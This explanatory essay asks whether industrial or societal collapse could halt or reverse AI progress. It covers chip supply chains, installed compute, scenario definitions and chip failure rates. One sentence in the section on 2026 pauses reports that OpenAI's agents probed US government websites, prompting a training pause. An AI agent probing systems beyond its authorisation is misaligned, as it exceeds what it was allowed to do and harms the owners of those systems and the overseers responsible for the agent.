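# Peak compute: whether industrial or societal collapse could halt AI progress and reverse it

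## What frontier AI needs from the industrial economy

Peak compute is the moment after which the world's working AI compute falls and does not recover for decades. Compute means the calculation available to train or run AI systems, and also the chips that supply it. The phrase "peak compute" has no settled use in the literature, and no such peak has occurred. The stock of AI chips has multiplied since 2022 and is still growing quickly. But frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, runs on hardware that only a large and specialised world economy can make. If that economy broke down, AI could stop advancing, and a deep enough breakdown could take away systems that people already use. The likelihood of either outcome depends first on what the hardware is, who makes it, how much of it exists and how much of it needs regular replacement.

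### Training, inference and weights

The AI models behind today's chatbots are files of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training feeds a model a very large amount of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Both consist of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, but so much of it that developers need chips that perform many operations in parallel.

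Training a frontier model occupies thousands of these chips for weeks. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, gives an estimate of 10,000 Nvidia chips for GPT-3 (2020) and a reported figure of 25,000 chips of a newer type for GPT-4 (2023). Inference takes far less hardware per answer, but it never stops, because every question requires a new calculation. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and serving about a billion users. Both jobs use the same kinds of chips, so a company that lost part of its hardware could keep its products running for a time by giving up research, and progress would then stop well before people lost the use of existing models.

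A model's weights take up little storage. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* converts GPT-3's 175 billion parameters into about 700 gigabytes, and a model ten times larger would still fit on one large hard drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing, but it is useless without suitable chips to run it on. The installed base, meaning all the AI chips already in working order, therefore limits both training and inference.

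### From silicon to a powered rack

The main designers of AI chips are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Designing a leading chip takes a year or more and produces a set of files that describe the layout of its circuits. Most designers don't own fabs, the factories that make chips, so they send the files to a company that does.

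The raw material is silicon, which suppliers grow in furnaces to extreme purity, slice into discs (wafers) 300 millimetres across and polish very smooth, since a speck of dirt can ruin a circuit. Many of the wafers come from Japan, which also makes roughly half of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in the next step. Both estimates come from *The Geography of Compute*, an essay on the industry's history, and are rougher than the figures for the later steps.

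The fab then prints the circuit by lithography. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, and a machine projects ultraviolet light onto it through a mask, which works like a stencil. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, chemicals etch the material underneath through the gaps, and the fab washes the rest of the coating away. Other machines implant substances that change the silicon's electrical behaviour, lay down metal for the wiring and grind the surface flat. The fab repeats this cycle layer by layer, in what Grunewald and Phenicie describe as hundreds of steps.

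A chip's finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows features smaller than a virus. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all of the world's EUV lithography machines. Each can weigh 165 tons and costs more than $200 million. ASML builds about forty a year and has only three major customers for them, according to *The Geography of Compute*.

The fab around these machines costs billions of dollars and takes several years to build. The best source for the market shares of companies that run fabs is Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), which gives figures for 2024. That year, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had over 60% of contract chipmaking (making chips to other firms' designs) and made 90% of advanced chips. Samsung, in South Korea, was second in contract chipmaking with around 13%, and Taiwan's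 United Microelectronics Corporation had about 6%. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) also puts TSMC's share of advanced chips above 90%, but says it makes more than half of all the world's chips, which is probably its share of contract chipmaking only.

Frontier AI depends almost entirely on one chip manufacturer, TSMC. Epoch AI points out that TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, although it is investing in fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany. The main exception is Huawei, which lost access to TSMC through American export controls. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. A war over Taiwan would therefore threaten almost all new supply at once. This geography is fairly recent, though. According to Stanford University, American fabs' share of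 world chip production fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% by 2021, so the industry can move, but it has taken decades to do so.

A fast processor also needs memory that can feed it data quickly enough. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips with wires running vertically through the silicon. The Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American firm Micron is the third large supplier. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025.

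In packaging, machines cut the finished wafer into chips, test them and mount the good ones beside stacks of HBM on an interposer, a base whose dense wiring carries data between processor and memory. TSMC also does this step for Nvidia's chips, so the Korean memory has to reach TSMC first. A final test at extreme temperatures and voltages weeds out weak chips. Since every package needs all of these parts, output can grow only as fast as the slowest supplier's.

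The finished chip draws about a kilowatt at full load, roughly what an average American household uses. In an Nvidia system that Stanford University describes, one rack holds 72 such chips and gives off 120 kilowatts of heat. Air cooling cannot remove that much heat, so pumps push liquid through plates against the chips, and large units, usually on the roof, release the heat outdoors. High-speed cables link the chips and racks so that thousands of processors can work on one training run.

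### The scale in late 2026

Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents. The Nvidia H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and a chip that can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second counts as two H100s. *AI Chip Sales* bases the unit on rated rather than measured performance, and its totals cover chips delivered, with no explicit deduction for those since retired. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Around 16 million of these were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, assuming installation takes three months, and this is the better estimate of the installed base.

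Most of that hardware is in the United States and belongs to a few firms. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world total in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The largest AI data centre by power capacity is an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its capacity at about 1,037 megawatts as of November, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The data centre figures cover computing hardware but not cooling, and a site may use less than its capacity.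 They are estimates based partly on satellite images and permits, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Colossus 2 ranks first by computing power, with about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, and New Carlisle falls to third with 818,000, according to Epoch AI. New Carlisle therefore has a third less rated computation per megawatt than Colossus 2. The 96 sites in the same database have 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing hardware, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads, and typically consume 60–80% of capacity. In September 2026, when the database held 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated in *AI data centers* that it covered 44% of global AI compute. Construction continues at a much larger scale. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system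 of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and two million chips if past growth continued.

Most of the money comes from a few companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720–740 billion. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. These totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and exclude all other companies. Most of the third-quarter spending went on chips and server sites, according to a Financial Times tally cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Epoch AI estimates that American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%.

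Growth rates for AI compute measure different things. According to Epoch AI's newest figures on chip sales, from October 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about six times a year. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports growth in capacity, which was 2.6 times in a year, or 4.6 times on an index of how well the hardware runs AI agents, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, that total capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, covers a longer period that includes the surge of 2023.

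Epoch AI calculates that since August 2024, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, while the highest electrical capacity of any single site has doubled every ten months. Newer chips do more work per watt, which explains at least part of the gap.

At this growth rate, most AI compute is recent. If annual deliveries keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, the last twelve months' deliveries make up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of all the compute ever delivered, and the last two years' make up 1 − 1/2.5², or 84%. Growth in AI compute therefore depends almost entirely on recent shipments from the fabs. If shipments stopped, the installed base would stop growing once operators had installed the chips already on their way.

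### What must keep flowing and what lasts

A data centre needs continuous electricity and cooling, technicians, and spare parts for the chips, pumps, cables and power units that fail. The rate at which these parts fail determines how long existing data centres would survive if cut off from suppliers. A fab's needs are more numerous and more exacting: fresh wafers, masks, specialised gases and chemicals, and engineers to maintain and improve a process that is otherwise almost fully automated. According to *The Geography of Compute*, a leading fab depends on uninterrupted servicing from the Netherlands, materials from Japan and the skill of tens of thousands of engineers. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and do not fully write down, so it lasts only while those engineers keep working and training successors.

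Weights, research papers and chip designs are information, and they survive as long as somebody maintains a few copies. Buildings and power lines stand for decades with modest upkeep. A chip can run for years without the fab that made it, but nobody can copy it like a file.

Developers also replace chips that haven't worn out, because newer ones do more per dollar and per watt. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The old chips were often kept for less demanding work. Without newer chips, developers would lose this reason to switch, and operators would have good reason to run the old hardware until it broke.

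A power cut stops AI at once, but the chips and weights are still there when the electricity returns. A halt in chip deliveries ends growth immediately, though users may not notice for months. Breaks further up the supply chain take longer to repair. The largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, whereas a fab takes several, and both times depend on ASML, the wafer makers and the chemical plants still delivering.

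## How a plateau, a setback, a collapse and a retreat differ

AI progress could stop because researchers run out of ideas or because chip fabs close, and either could happen without the other. Three quantities distinguish these cases, and any of them can change while the other two hold steady.

Working compute is the amount of computation that AI chips can perform, counting only chips that work and have electricity and cooling. Replacement capacity is how fast industry could supply new chips if buyers wanted them, which may be much faster than it is supplying them. Usable capability is the performance of the best AI system that people can use, however old it is.

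In a plateau, AI capability stops rising although the industry that supports it keeps working. In a setback, a shock cuts the supply of compute, but the world can still restore it and does so within years. In a collapse, the world loses the ability to replace lost compute, for decades or for good. In a retreat, the best AI that people can use becomes worse than it was before.

| | Working compute | Replacement capacity | Usable capability |
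|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Steady or rising | Intact | Stops rising |
| Setback | Stops growing or falls, then recovers | Cut, then restored within years | May stall or dip for a time |
| Collapse | Falls as chips fail | Lost for decades or for good | May rise, hold or fall |
| Retreat | Usually falls | May be intact or lost | Falls below its earlier level |

A retreat can accompany a setback or a collapse, because the term describes what happens to users rather than to the industry. A collapse would not necessarily bring a retreat right away, since the weights and most of the chips would initially remain.

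Working compute shrinks only when chips fail faster than new ones arrive. At recent growth rates, the last twelve months' deliveries make up about 60% of the stock. If, for illustration, a tenth of the stock failed each year, deliveries could fall by five-sixths before working compute peaked and began to shrink.

The phrase "peak compute" borrows loosely from "peak oil", the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and starts to decline. Peak oil refers to the barrels produced each year, which are used up when burned, while peak compute refers to the total stock of working chips, which can keep growing for years after chip output has peaked. Peak oil also implies that a finite resource is running out, whereas a war or a lack of engineers could cause peak compute while raw materials were still plentiful. A world that gave up AI by choice would also pass the peak, as its chips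 wore out and nobody replaced them.

### Older definitions of collapse

Archaeologists and philosophers have defined collapse for whole societies. Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". By his definition, a society must have been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations, and the loss must take no more than a few decades. Tainter counts slower or milder losses as weakness and decline. He also excludes the end of the Carolingian Empire, which he considers a failed attempt to build an empire.

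Tainter's signs of collapse include less specialisation, trade, flow of information and central control. An industry that combines Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory in Taiwan could hardly survive those losses, so a worldwide collapse in his sense would almost certainly include a collapse of the chip supply. But the chip supply could also collapse without a societal collapse, for example if a war destroyed the leading fabs and left most of the world's governments, cities and farms working much as before. Frontier AI is also too new to be part of an established level of complexity, which Tainter's definition requires, so its loss alone would not count as a societal collapse.

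A more recent definition is based on capacities rather than political structure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines civilizational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain today's global civilization. The paper treats AI as a possible cause of this decline, but the definition applies equally well when AI is among the things lost. It sets no numerical threshold, and anyone who applies it has to say which functions matter and how much recovery would count as restoration. For AI compute, the function that matters is replacing chips, and a reasonable test of restoration is whether working compute regains its old peak.

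Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether recovery is possible. A society that can recover may still take centuries to rebuild, so its failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that it never will. A claim that a collapse is permanent needs a reason why rebuilding would stay impossible. Evidence that fabs are slow to rebuild therefore supports the claim that a collapse would hold back AI for decades, but not that it would do so permanently.

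In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) sorts humanity's possible long-term futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Posthumanity is his term for a level of technological or economic development that would radically change the human condition, for example by making lives many times longer. His plateau covers technology in general and lasts indefinitely, whereas an AI plateau might last five years. He calls the breakdown of global civilization a potentially recoverable setback because he is comparing it with extinction, but for AI the same event would be a collapse.

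These trajectories rest on what Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The order of discovery may vary, but a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as instruments and knowledge improve elsewhere, until even a small effort succeeds. Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false if some capability is physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited time, or if it depends on a technology that nobody ever gets round to developing.

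Anyone who thinks AI will stop forever must either reject the conjecture or argue that development will effectively cease. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive without ever being able to rebuild civilization. He notes that all past collapses were local and that other societies carried on. He also doubts that repeated collapses could hold back technology forever, because the cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization but never strong enough to exterminate humanity. If each cycle had even a 10% chance of ending the pattern, the chance that it would last twenty cycles would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

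This is a good argument against a permanent halt but a weak one against a long halt. The conjecture sets no deadline, and Bostrom suggests a hundred thousand years as a time horizon for extinction. A fifty-year gap in AI progress would be very short on that scale, though it could last a person's whole career.

### Winters, stalls and slower growth

In the AI winters of the mid-1970s and late 1980s onward, disappointing results led governments and companies to cut their funding for AI. The winters were closer to a plateau than to a collapse, because money and ideas ran short while the hardware industry grew. Chips kept doubling in computing power about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law that lasted five decades, so AI research that stopped for ten years could have resumed with chips about 32 times as powerful. A new winter could do more damage to the supply of compute, because AI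 companies are now among the chip industry's most important customers and an investment crash would cut their orders.

The best-known official scenario for a halt is "Progress stalls", which comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and appears in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In this scenario, AI capabilities in 2030 are much the same as in 2025. AI systems can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up, lose track of long tasks and need a lot of human help. The historical comparison is with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Drag and the sound barrier made faster flight impractical, but manufacturers went on building aircraft.

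The aircraft are a clear example of a plateau, but the scenario is broader. Diminishing returns from larger training runs or a lack of new algorithms could cause it, and these would leave the industry intact. Limited access to computing resources or a large drop in investment could also cause it, and either could reflect damage to the industry. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) also lists public caution and policies that stall development, intentionally or not. The scenario is defined by capability alone, so it could describe a plateau, a setback or the early years of a collapse.

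The OECD also gives reasons to doubt a complete stall. Some useful algorithmic innovation is likely over five years, and more compute should bring at least small improvements even if the returns disappoint. In the stall scenario, AI systems in mid-2030 can complete software engineering tasks that take a human expert about four hours, with a success rate above 50%. The OECD reached that figure by assuming that systems would level off at double the task length they could manage at the time of its analysis. But in May 2026 the research organisation METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could already manage tasks of 16 hours or more. Progress did not stall at the 2025 level, though it could still stall at a higher one.

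Capability does not fall in any of these official scenarios. In the OECD's other three, progress slows, continues or accelerates, and the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses a similar division. The "Plateau" scenario in *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes an AI industry that hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. All of these scenarios more or less assume that the hardware industry survives, which is reasonable for planning over a few years but leaves the question of a collapse open.

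Growth can also slow without stopping. Epoch AI argues that larger investments in compute take longer to pay off, and that investors will not commit to the next step until they have seen the results of the last. A company can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. The times lengthen once the company needs new buildings or factories:

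| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time between planning a project and putting the resulting model into use. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which it estimated had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. Simply extrapolating that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but accounting for the longer lead times delays it to about 2035.

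Faster construction could shorten the delay. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes up to two years, and a government in a hurry could pay for similar speed elsewhere. Better forecasts of economic returns would also let investors commit sooner. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be half as large as its main estimate, but still expects a slowdown. Sales figures so far neither confirm nor rule out a further slowdown.

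If Epoch AI is right, working compute in 2035 will still be much larger than today, and the industry will have more capacity to replace it. Capability would probably also rise more slowly, since researchers could run fewer or smaller experiments. This would not be a plateau or a collapse, because the stock of compute can keep growing long after its growth rate has peaked.

### Pauses, blackouts and a single surviving chip industry

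In 2026 AI companies also paused some of their work on purpose. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the company paused part of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported a broader pause on training OpenAI's latest models in September, after OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

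The chips and factories were unaffected, so these pauses could end as soon as the companies decided to resume. To stop AI permanently by choice, every country and any underground group with enough hardware would have to give up development. Bostrom doubts that such a decision could be adopted everywhere and last for thousands of years. A long worldwide pause would be a plateau at first. It might become a collapse if it lasted so long that chip suppliers closed and their engineers retired without successors, but a pause of a few weeks at two companies is far too short and limited to cause that.

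Pauses also show why public access to a system matters. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the best model in existence may be better than anything the public can use. The public has lost nothing it had before, so this isn't a retreat. If a company withdrew the best public model and nobody offered an equal, that would be a retreat for users, even if every chip still worked.

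A world with models but no electricity is in the opposite position. The weights and chips would be intact, but working compute would be zero and every user would lose AI at once. This is a retreat whether the blackout lasts a day or fifty years. If power returned within a few years and the fabs restarted, it would also be a setback. If power didn't return in that time, the fabs and their suppliers would stay idle, their workers would lose their skills, and the retreat would become part of a collapse.

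The hardest case to classify is a world in which only one country keeps its fabs. People elsewhere might lose access to frontier AI, but the frontier could still advance in that country. Because the definitions used here are global, the classification depends on how much that country can make. Suppose that only Huawei's manufacturing chain survived, with all its suppliers and constant output. Recent world deliveries equal 60% of today's stock per year, and Huawei's share of them is 6%, so it would add 3.6% of today's stock each year. If a tenth of all chips failed annually, this would eventually sustain 36% of today's working compute. The world would have passed peak compute if output stayed at that level, but a company with no competitors and customers everywhere would have a strong incentive to expand. A setback therefore seems more likely than a collapse.

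Tainter would probably doubt that one country could carry on alone. Matthew Butterick, in an essay with the same title as Tainter's book, quotes his view that "No longer can any individual nation collapse" and that the next collapse will be global. Butterick explains that a country that weakened itself would invite another to dominate it, so rivals keep pace with one another and eventually fall together. This argument is about states and doesn't show that all chip industries would fail at the same time. The more practical difficulty is that a fab also needs outside suppliers. A country that kept TSMC's buildings but lost ASML's engineers and Japan's chemicals would keep its replacement capacity only until its spare parts ran out.

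### Telling a plateau from an early collapse

AI capability is a poor way to tell the four apart in the first years. It would be flat in a plateau, but it might also be flat in a collapse while operators kept the old chips running. It could rise for a while after the last fab closed if researchers found better methods. Chip deliveries are more informative, but they can fall either because buyers have lost interest or because suppliers cannot produce.

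Prices help show whether demand or supply has failed. If demand has fallen sharply, chips and rented computing time should get cheaper, and fabs should have idle machines that they could restart when orders return. If supply has failed, prices should rise while deliveries fall. Operators would put off retiring old chips, strip broken servers for parts and reserve the remaining hardware for whoever could pay most. But a plateau can happen without weak demand. In the OECD's stall scenario, businesses keep adopting AI after progress stops, so compute could keep growing to serve them.

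Training results give another clue to the cause. If developers use far more compute and get hardly any improvement, the problem is their methods. The problem is supply if they cannot get the chips for a larger run that they have good reason to think would work.

It is harder to tell a setback from a collapse, because both begin with interrupted deliveries, and a weak quarter or two is little evidence of which one is happening. Better evidence comes from further up the supply chain. In a setback, ASML or a successor can still build lithography machines, damaged plants return to their earlier output, and experienced engineers are training new ones. In a collapse, repairs take longer each time and some never succeed, because the supplier of a part or the last person who understood a process is gone.

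### The argument for a lasting halt

The case that AI progress will stop for decades because of an industrial or societal breakdown needs four premises:

1. Frontier AI needs a continuous industrial supply of chips, parts, power and skilled labour.
2. Some event or trend will cut that supply.
3. The installed base and better algorithms cannot make up for the loss.
4. Nobody will be able to restore the supply for decades.

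If all four are true, AI stops advancing for decades. If nothing cuts the supply, progress may still stop, but that would be a plateau. If the surviving chips and better methods can make up for the loss, capability keeps rising even during a collapse. If engineers can restore production within a few years, the halt is a setback.

Dependence on a continuous supply is the easiest premise to support, since most AI compute is recent and nearly all of it comes from one manufacturer. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn, about catastrophes in general, that evidence for one step doesn't necessarily support the rest of the path. Taiwan's importance means a war there could do a lot of damage, but it doesn't show that a war will happen or that the rest of the world would need decades to recover. A plausible argument can also be unlikely if it needs several things to go wrong. As an illustration rather than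 an estimate, if dependence on the supply were certain and each of the other three premises had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 12.5% chance of being true.

A retreat requires a stronger version of the third premise. Progress halts if the remaining chips and better algorithms cannot produce a model superior to the best existing one, but it reverses only if they cannot even keep a model that good in use. Existing models are already trained, and a company that splits its compute equally between research and users, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, could lose half of it before having to shrink its service.

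Further losses would force it to ration access, and many people might have to use smaller, weaker models. That would be a retreat for them, although chip owners could make it better or worse by moving chips between research and services. Everyone would lose the best existing model only if the world lost so much working compute that nobody could run a single copy of it or of anything equally good. Better algorithms would make this even less likely, because they reduce the hardware needed for a given level of capability.

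## How fast existing AI would be lost if chip production stopped

If every chip factory stopped tomorrow, the number of working AI chips would fall at a rate that depends mostly on the share that fail permanently each year.

### A model of a shrinking stock

Let K₀ be working compute on the day deliveries end, and let f be the fraction of it that fails each year. After one year K₀(1 − f) is left. The same fraction of the remainder fails in the second year, and so on, so after t years the stock is

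K(t) = K₀(1 − f)ᵗ

Setting K(t) to half of K₀ and solving for t gives the half-life, ln(0.5)/ln(1 − f), where ln is the natural logarithm. The same method gives the time to lose any other share.

| Share failing each year | Time to lose half | Time to lose 90% | Time to lose 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 114 years | 228 years |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 45 years | 90 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 22 years | 44 years |
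| 15% | 4.3 years | 14 years | 28 years |
| 28% | 2.1 years | 7 years | 14 years |

Another way to measure a loss is by how much past growth it undoes. If the stock was growing by a factor of g each year before the halt and a share s of it remains, the world is back at the level of ln(1/s)/ln(g) years before the halt. Of the growth rates given earlier, the 2.6 from Epoch AI fits best, because it measures capacity rather than sales. The choice makes little difference, and even the older estimate of 3.3 only shortens the times by about a fifth:

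| Growth per year before the halt | Half lost | 90% lost | 99% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 9 months of growth | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 2.6 times | 9 months | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 3.3 times | 7 months | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

The formula assumes steady past growth, but growth was faster in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's records of quarterly deliveries total about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2023 and roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. Losing 92% of the chips at the end of 2025 would therefore have set the world's computing power back about two years, whereas the formula with g = 2.5 gives 2.8. The records omit some chips from before 2024, so the true figure is between the two.

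AI chips wear out much more slowly than the stock of them has recently grown. If 10% of chips failed each year, the stock would take about nine years to lose what it gained in its last year, when it grew 2.6-fold. Even if 28% failed each year, it would take nearly three years. Single sites have grown just as quickly. Colossus 2 could lose 93% of its 1.11 million H100-equivalents and still match the largest AI data centre of August 2024, which had 80,000 according to Epoch AI.

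If available compute fell back to its 2024 level, people would still have the weights of models trained since then. They could keep running those models, but with longer waits and higher prices.

### How often chips fail

A popular claim is that AI chips last three years at most. Shilov reported in Tom's Hardware that an unnamed Google architect expected them to last one to three years under heavy use. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the architect's quote to a post by an anonymous investor. The quote seems to come from a service that pays industry insiders by the hour for interviews. Goedecke points out that such a service rewards people for sounding confident, and that an architect who knew Google's real failure rate would probably have given it.

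Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, provides better evidence because researchers tracked the failures of its Nvidia chips. The chips sat in stacked cages cooled by air blown in from below. In the bottom cages, over 95% of the chips survived three years. Over 90% of the chips nearest the cold air in those cages survived six years, compared with over 60% of those in the highest positions, according to Goedecke. Those figures imply annual losses of less than 2% in the coolest positions and up to about 8% in the warmest. The half-life of the same model of chip can therefore range from about eight years to more than thirty, depending on how well it is cooled.

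Companies also report long chip lifetimes. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with A100s, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100. Goedecke is somewhat cautious about such statements, since Amazon might have had unused A100s to replace failed ones, but they are hard to reconcile with a three-year limit.

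Newer chips draw more power and may well be less reliable. The usual figure is an annual failure rate of 9%, which Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. It is based on faults that interrupted training, some of which technicians can repair, so the rate of permanent loss was probably lower. Gil Luria, a financial analyst whom Gulf News quotes, says today's processors fail more often than older ones and sometimes burn out from the heat.

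Evidence on the newest hardware is thin. *GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned collection of research notes, cites an eleven-month Meta study of 24,000 A100s in heavy use, in which individual chips rarely failed. It also reports a claim, attributed to the analyst Dylan Patel, that 15% of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips go back for repair or replacement. The notes attribute these returns to early defects, which testing can catch. If so, a stock of new chips would lose more in its first months than later, and the survivors would be fairly reliable.

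It seems reasonable to guess that data centres with power, cooling and staff would lose 5–10% of their chips each year, and so half of them in about 7 to 14 years. The actual loss rate could be higher, because nobody has yet run the latest chips for six years.

The constant rate is also a simplification, since chips may wear out at about the same age. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every chip failed after exactly six years. About 60% of today's compute is less than a year old and 84% is less than two, so the world would have 84% of its compute four years after the halt, 60% after five, and none after six. Real failures would be more spread out, but small losses in the first few years would not prove that later losses will be small.

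### Why owners retire chips that still work

Before ChatGPT, cloud companies typically assumed that their chips and servers would last about six years, according to the South China Morning Post. Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, a practice called depreciation, so assuming a longer life makes each year's profits look higher. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, considers two or three years more realistic. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro called such fears overstated. Epoch AI assumes a typical life of three to six years.

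If chips physically lasted three or six years on average, about 28% or 15% would fail each year, respectively (last two rows of the first table). But the dispute is mostly about how long a chip remains worth running. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with a fixed power supply can earn several times as much per kilowatt from new chips as from old ones. Once an old chip's electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for, the chip is worth almost nothing, even if it works perfectly. Goedecke's example is Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. Titan could have kept running, but it closed because its successor was a better use of money and maintenance.

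Luria estimates that AI chips lose 85–90% of their market value within three to four years because newer generations arrive quickly. Without newer generations, even A100s would be worth repairing. Operators would also have a reason to run their hardware more gently, and the same architect who estimated that it lasts three years at most says this prolongs its life. After a halt, many chips would therefore stay in service much longer than the lifetimes used in today's accounts.

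### Spare parts and stored weights

A processor is useless if the server around it fails. Pumps, fans and drives wear out, and the capacitors in power supplies leak or dry out with age. Electronics often become troublesome after ten to fifteen years. If 5% of processors failed each year and irreplaceable faults elsewhere disabled another 10% of the survivors, the total annual loss would be 14.5%, and the half-life of the working processors would drop from 13.5 years to 4.4. These rates are only illustrative, but they show that faults in cheap parts could disable more processors than faults in the processors themselves.

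Whether the other parts can be replaced depends on which chip production has stopped. If a war destroyed only the leading fabs, factories elsewhere could still make pumps, cables, power supplies and the simpler chips inside them. If all chip production ended, new drives and power supplies would run short, since they contain control chips. Technicians would then have to strip some servers for parts to repair others.

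Stripping some racks to repair others works well as long as there are technicians to do it. If each rack holds 72 chips and 95% of all the chips still work, the chance that a given rack has all 72 working is 0.95⁷², or about 2.5%, so nearly every rack would have at least one failed chip. By moving chips between racks, technicians could fill 95 of every 100 racks with working chips and keep the other five for parts.

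The weights need to be recopied periodically because no drive can be relied on to last for decades. If each drive had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and failures were independent, the chance of losing three copies in the same year would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. With six copies it would be one in a million. A custodian who replaced each failed drive from a stockpile could keep the weights for a very long time. The copies need to be in different places because fires, floods and wars can destroy several drives at once.

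Open-weight models already have that protection, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months, slightly more than in October 2025. If every closed laboratory disappeared along with its weights, users would fall back to models about as good as the frontier of four months earlier. That would be a small loss, and no company could withdraw the copies people had already downloaded. Anyone who wanted to preserve AI would also have to store compatible chips and the software to run the weights.

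### Why training would end first

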